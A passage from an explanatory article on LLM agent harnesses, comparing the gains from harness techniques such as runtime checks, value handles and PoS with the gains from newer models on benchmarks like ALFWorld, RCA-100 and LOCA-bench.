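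These checks raised scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points more than written safety instructions did. They recovered 19.9% of failed runs and wrongly interfered in 0.5% of cases. That is worthwhile for a small addition, but about four in five failures remain. The scenarios need only about two dependent steps on average, so they hardly test an agent's memory over a long task. A check for redundant calls would be more valuable to the traveller's agent, which might otherwise buy the same ticket twice after an unclear reply.

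### Lasting remedies and temporary ones

Some of these changes solve problems that no improvement in the model can, such as getting a long address past a tool's length limit. If the harness has deleted the analyst's first question, the model cannot know which company she meant, unless its network keeps a memory between calls. Even for a model that never makes a mistake, using a handle saves the time and money of writing out 4,000 tokens. Programmers keep long values in variables for much the same reason.

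Other changes make up for weaknesses that a better model might not have. On ALFWorld, PoS added 26 points to the success rate of Qwen3.7-Plus, the weakest of the three models, 13 to Kimi K3's and 4 to that of GLM-5.3, the strongest. GLM-5.3 already succeeded in 93.3% of tasks without PoS, so it had little room to gain. The share of failures that PoS removed fell much more slowly as models improved, from 70% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 68% for Kimi K3 and 56% for GLM-5.3. On RCA-100, where all three models did poorly on their own, the strongest gained as much as the weakest.

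LOCA-bench results allow a comparison between the gain from a new harness and the gain from a new model. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, published in February 2026, GLM-4.7 averaged 35.2% over all lengths and Kimi K2 Thinking 31.2%. In Luo and colleagues' tests eight months later, their successors GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 62.9% and 69.7% with the raw history. The new models gained 28 and 39 points, and PoS added another 8 and 5. The two teams may have set up the tests somewhat differently, and a new model can differ from the old one in size, training and network design at once. Even so, waiting for Kimi K3 might have improved results more than building an elaborate harness for Kimi K2.

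PACE's losses on LOCA-bench, like those of the larger Qwen models in Rakhsha and colleagues' games, came from a harness that left out history the model could have used. Each component is therefore worth retesting when the model changes, and removing if it no longer helps. The retest can also show that the new model needs more support than the old one, as Sonnet 4.6 did on company filings.

The two remedies are also becoming harder to separate, because developers train models to use particular tools, notes and methods of compaction. A technique that starts in the harness can therefore become a skill of the model. Notes hurt DeepSeek-V3.2 and helped GPT-5.2 in the same harness, probably because the models differed in how well they could use notes. Training might teach a model to organize its notes by city without a hint, or to write a program when a result is too long to copy. The model would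 then need less guidance from the harness but would still rely on it to store the notes and run the program.
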